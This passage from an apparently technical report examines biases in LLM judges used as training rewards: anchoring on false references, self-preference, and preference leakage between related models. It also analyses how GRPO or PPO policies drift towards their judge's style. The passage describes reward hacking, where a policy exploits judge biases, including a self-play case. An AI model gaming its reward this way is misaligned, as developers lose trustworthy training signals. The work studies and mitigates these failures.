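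Other results support this explanation. On one dataset, accuracy hardly changed when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer. Accuracy fell more when the false reference named a famous person and less for facts that change quickly, where a judge is probably less sure of its own answer. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop in accuracy for random references on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased that drop to 66.2 points but reduced the drop for plausible references to 17.8.

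The experiment covers only factual questions, and its references are deliberately false. A judge that rejects "Bing Russell" breaks its instructions but would do no harm in training. But it might also reject a correct reference when its own knowledge is wrong or out of date, which would harm training.

### Too much weight and too little

Judges can thus give too much weight to an irrelevant number and too little to a reference that conflicts with their own answer. One possible explanation is that a judge relies on outside information when it has low confidence in its own answer. It has a stored answer for who Mowgli's enemy is, but none for whether a poem deserves 4.6 or 4.2. This is conjecture, since none of these studies varied both the judge's confidence and the kind of information it received.

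Yeadon and colleagues found that judges do follow false references in physics. They altered the correct solutions to 1,151 questions, for instance by changing a sign or multiplying a value by ten. Without a solution, the models' average mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks. The error was 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with the false one. Judges may find a wrong sign harder to notice than a wrong name because they have to work through the physics to catch it. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that plausible errors in a reference misled GPT-4o, the model that rejected many of the random references here.

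Newer judges may also follow references more closely. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, so it nearly always graded against the false reference as instructed. In the physics experiment, the error of its successor, GPT-5.2, rose from 13.1% without a solution to 38.1% with a false one. For judges like these, accepting a faulty reference is a greater risk than overruling a correct one.

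False solutions affected the ranking of the physics answers less than the marks. The ranking's correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 without a solution and 0.77 with a false one. But this correlation is computed across answers to different questions. GRPO needs the right order among answers to the same question, where a false solution can lead the judge to penalise exactly the correct ones.

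### Why a self-written reference hides the conflict

A reference written by the judge seldom contradicts the answer the judge would otherwise favor, so a developer who tests a judge with its own references will probably find that it follows them reliably. This result is weak evidence of how the judge would treat a verified key on questions it gets wrong. With self-written references, the judge's mistakes show up as wrong verdicts on candidates, as Lin and colleagues observed.

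The hidden problem may be smaller than the experiment with false references suggests. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, when GPT-4o had human-written reference answers, it judged nearly as well on questions it had got wrong as on those it had got right. It may accept true corrections more readily than false ones.

### Valid answers that differ from the reference

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how often a judge rejects valid answers that its references leave out. Of 624 answers to factual questions, a judge that saw only the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the list of reference answers was incomplete.

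They reduced these rejections by having the judge accept answers that matched a reference and check the others against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search used only the question, so the candidate answer couldn't influence the evidence. On new answers, the average credit lost by correct ones fell from 0.198 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method was also somewhat more lenient with wrong answers, whose average credit rose from 0.027 to 0.073.

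The judge's instructions can make resemblance to the reference part of the score. One prompt that Shi and colleagues tested has the judge pick the response closer to the reference in meaning and style. A policy trained with this prompt would learn to imitate the reference's style because the instruction rewards it, not because of anchoring. By contrast, a proof-grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) treats the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so a proof that follows the reference is good enough, but other approaches can also earn full marks.

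A reference's length or format may also act as an anchor, but this is still conjecture because none of the four main experiments here varied length or format separately. A test of length would have to distinguish anchoring from a general preference for long answers. Suppose a judge scores a short and a long answer with the same content, first beside a short reference and then beside a long one. If the long answer gets 4 and the short one 3 both times, the judge prefers long answers. If each answer gets 4 beside the reference of its own length and 3 beside the other, the judge favors answers that are similar in length to the reference.

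Comparing two unlabelled responses in both orders gives some protection against anchoring. Because their scores sum to 1, the judge can't penalise both for differing from each other. This protection disappears if the prompt labels the reference.

### Checks before training

Developers should leave scores out of the judge's prompt, including any earlier scores for the candidate response. If the prompt has to include a scored reference, the results from Li and colleagues suggest using one with full marks.

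Using several references helps only if they differ in approach, length and layout, since five paraphrases of one solution still show the judge only one way to answer. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better proof grading from a multi-step procedure with a set of reference solutions than from a single judgment. Both the procedure and the references changed, so the references alone may not account for the gain.

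The most direct check for anchoring is to score a sample of candidates again with each reference replaced by a different but equally good one. If 5% of verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun and 15% change with the new reference, a sample of 200 candidates is enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be chance. When the reference is an answer key, the sample should include questions that the judge gets wrong without the key, paired with verified answers, because only those test whether a correct key changes the judge's verdict.

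## Self-preference when judge, reference and candidate share a model

The score can also depend on which model wrote the reference, even when the references are equally good. A judge's self-preference, its tendency to overrate text like its own, can favour the reference, the candidate or both.

Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be the better one. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weak model's 90% of the time, it may be biased, or 90% of its answers may be better.

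### Measuring bias apart from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's verdicts with "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give them. If the judge's answer is better than its opponent's by δ, and the judge adds a bonus b for its own text, the score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

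On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so the judge slightly underrated itself. Small models had much higher bias scores. Against the same Llama model, the score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gold judgments matched human choices on only 74 of 100 pairs.

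A judge can have a high bias score without favouring its own answers. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers 50% of the time. If those answers should win only 8% of the time, its bias score is 42 points even though b is zero.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test for this. They took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, and replaced it with another model's answer that also lost to the same opponent. A judge that votes for both losing answers equally often makes mistakes but doesn't favour itself. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval:

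| Judge's parameters | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge in *Beyond the Surface* scored high because it was choosing at random. The larger judges voted for their own worse answers less often, but self-preference accounts for more of those votes. Across 37,448 comparisons from earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' general errors. The remaining bias reached 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but was absent for the same model on a set of maths problems.

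In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality before measuring self-preference. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions from 0 to 10. The researchers kept pairs of answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with similarly scored ones, in both orders. The bias measure is how often the model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

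Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307, the highest of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, so it favoured other models' answers. Seven models failed a basic check because they picked the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

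The pairs may be less closely matched than the method assumes. When GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the gap the researchers allowed within a pair.

The baseline also doesn't correct for a judge's general preferences. It counts both answers in every pair, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. If a judge favors bullet points and often writes them, its own answers will win more often than this baseline, even if it favors other models' bullet points just as much. This matters less for training, where a preference for text like the judge's own has the same effect whatever its cause.

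### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers proposed two causes of self-preference in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned models on different tasks and found that self-preference rose roughly in line with the models' ability to recognise their own summaries. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested instead that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Such text has low perplexity, which means that the judge assigns its words high probability.

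Later work weakens the original evidence for recognition. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both models voted for their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. This result covers only the models as released, so the link that Panickssery and colleagues found after fine-tuning may still hold.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations. Their judges checked responses against yes/no criteria, such as whether a program passes a given test. For responses that failed a criterion, the researchers compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

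On programming problems, the average ratio for nine open models was 1.88 when the judge identified its response as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. This fits the recognition account, but a judge might also guess that it wrote any program that looks correct to it. Familiarity didn't explain the bias on these problems, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the responses that each judge found most probable. On medical advice and simple instructions, the ratio was close to 1, so the judges showed little bias.

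Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having models choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, did this 30 times, and then rated all the selections from 1 to 7. The models chose differently enough that a simple program could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

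Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The average preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This counts against familiarity as a cause, although a familiar choice of plot may affect a judge less than familiar wording does.

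The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labeled it as the judge's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. In a second test with research proposals, the label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the rating for feasibility. When a judge writes its own reference, the prompt should therefore not label it with a phrase such as "your answer".

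Wording also seems to contribute to self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style before judging. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model without instruction training, the bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge can favour text written by another model if that model was trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other.

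The leakage score shows how much higher a judge rates its own student than another judge does. Suppose each of two judges gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%. Each student's average win rate is 50%, and its own judge exceeds that average by 10 points, or a fifth, so the leakage score is 20%. These are the results:

| Pair of judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
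|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased. The low scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA could mean neither favours its own student, or that both favour the same kind of text. Li and colleagues also found that the judges had trouble recognising their students' writing, which suggests a judge can favour text like its own without identifying the author. The effect grew with the share of a student's training data that came from the judge.

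Pombal and colleagues report that judges also tend to favour models from their own family. On medical advice, all three Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model, by 3 to 11 points out of 100. But two Llama judges and two Qwen judges overrated it too, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the effect comes from something in that model's answers that also raises scores from judges outside its family.

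### What the bias does to a reference-based score

The effect on a reference-based score follows from the sigmoid formula, although this is a derivation and not an experimental result. Suppose the judge adds b = 0.4 to the quality of any text like its own, and the candidate and the reference are equally good:

| Candidate | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the judge's text | Like the judge's text | 0.40 |
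| Like the judge's text | Like the judge's text | 0.50 |
| Unlike the judge's text | Unlike the judge's text | 0.50 |
| Like the judge's text | Unlike the judge's text | 0.60 |

If the judge also writes the reference and the policy is an unrelated model, every candidate is at a disadvantage, as in the first row. If one model is the judge, the policy and the reference writer, the self-preference bonuses cancel and the score is 0.50. If that model judges its own responses against a reference written by a person or an unrelated model, the score is 0.60.

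A bonus of 0.4 is realistic. If two judges each gave this bonus to their own students, and the students were equally good, the leakage score would be 20%. Li and colleagues measured 18–20% on AlpacaEval for the pairs that include Gemini. The highest score in their table, 37.1%, would correspond to a bonus of about 0.8.

### The pull towards the judge's style

In practice, candidates resemble the judge's text to different degrees. Let x measure this resemblance from 0 to 1, and let q be true quality. The score is then

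r = σ(q_candidate − q_reference + b · (x_candidate − x_reference))

Standardising rewards within a GRPO group removes nearly all of the reference's contribution to the bias, b · x_reference, because it is the same for every candidate. The candidates' own contribution, b · x_candidate, varies within the group, so it remains.

Suppose three equally good candidates have resemblances to the judge's text of 0, 0.5 and 1. They score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 against a judge-written reference, and 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 against a reference unlike the judge's text. GRPO normalizes both sets of scores to advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Changing who writes the reference therefore changes the average score, but the policy learns to write more like the judge in both cases.

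When the candidates also differ in quality, the bias still ranks a candidate with a resemblance of 1 above one with a resemblance of 0 unless the second is better by more than 0.4. At that threshold, an unbiased judge would prefer the second candidate 60% of the time.

The average score can look unbiased throughout training. Suppose a policy writes both the candidates and the references, and its responses are all equally good, but half resemble the judge's text. The judge-like candidates score 0.55 on average and the others 0.45, so training makes judge-like text more common. The average score stays at 0.50 because the references change too. If the references were fixed and unlike the judge's text, the average would rise from 0.55 to 0.60 as all the responses became judge-like, and developers could mistake this for an improvement in quality.

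PPO's penalty for drifting from the reference policy limits this pull but doesn't remove it. With a penalty strength of 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.10 for judge-like text multiplies its odds by exp(0.10/0.05), or about seven, at the optimum. If 50% of responses were judge-like at the start, 88% would be at the optimum.

Decoding the reference greedily may add to the effect if judges favour familiar text and the judge and policy started as the same model. A greedy reference will probably be more familiar to the judge than the sampled candidates. That would lower the candidates' scores overall and give an advantage to those most like the greedy response.

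The available experiments test this derivation only indirectly. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't train a policy to test this. *Preference Leakage* shows that a model can pick up features its judge favors, but the student models learned them by imitating the judge's answers, not from a reward.

In Zhou's self-play experiment, one Qwen model was both policy and judge, and the reward shaped the policy. The Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose more than that of the Llama and Gemma judges, which is consistent with self-preference. But the policy might have learned to exploit whichever judge it trained against, and the training used no reference responses.

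One could test the derivation directly by training copies of one policy with judges from two model families, using the same references for both. If the derivation is right, each copy's writing should move towards its judge's style.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Using a judge from a different model family removes any bonus that the policy's text gets at the start of training from being related to the original judge. But the new judge has its own biases, and training can still raise the policy's reward by shifting its responses towards them. The policy may also have been trained on the new judge's answers, in which case the two aren't independent even though they come from different families. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for others to check.

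A mixed panel dilutes one judge's bias. If one of five judges adds a bonus of 0.4 to responses that resemble its own and the others add none, such a response scores an average of 0.52 against an equally good outside reference, compared with 0.60 from the biased judge alone. If all five judges add the same bonus for the same features, the average stays at 0.60.

Pombal and colleagues found that, on programming problems, GPT-5 alone was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. A majority vote by GPT-5 and four judges from other families reduced this ratio to 4.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same panel lowered the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. The panel members still tended to pass the same failures, agreeing more often than chance would predict on criteria that every response had failed. Training may weaken a panel further, as Zhou found that combining judges'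 scores didn't hold up against self-play.

Using references from several models corrects only the part of the bias that comes from the reference. With one reference from the judge and one from an unrelated model, a judge-like candidate averages 0.55 and an equally good candidate in another style averages 0.45. This gap of 0.10 is the same as with either reference alone. Several references can still reduce noise and make average scores easier to interpret, but they barely reduce the policy's incentive to write like the judge.

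Statistical correction is meant to estimate and remove the bias. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the same prompts and judge each other's answers. They turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins a comparison and fall when it loses. For every comparison, a small neural network uses numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the prompt to adjust the verdict and how far it moves the ratings. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges, so the method needs no human labels.

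The researchers tested the correction on 100 new prompts with human preference labels. Before correction, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating they got from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human ratings had risen from 0.65 to 0.81. Leaving out the judge's own answer made the judges agree with each other slightly more, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. Resemblance to the judge's answer therefore seems useful for estimating the bias.

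However, a plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, higher than the corrected judges achieved individually. UDA's advantage is that, once trained, it can correct a single judge without running the other nine. It can't correct a preference that most of the judges share, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce one.

UDA also corrects ratings of whole models, and the researchers didn't test it as a reward for individual responses. When scoring individual responses, resemblance to the judge's answer can be a sign of quality. If the judge solves a maths problem correctly, correct candidates will tend to resemble its solution, and a correction that discounts resemblance could penalise them.

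Changing how the judge compares responses can directly reduce the candidates' share of the bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better response on five dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This lowered the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict sometimes increased the bias in the same experiment, and Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed effects.

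Developers could also rewrite the candidate and the reference in one style before judging, as Chen and colleagues did. In their experiment, this reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, so some of the preference may be for content rather than style. Rewriting takes an extra model call for each candidate, and training on the reward can no longer improve the clarity of the policy's writing, because the judge scores only the rewritten text.
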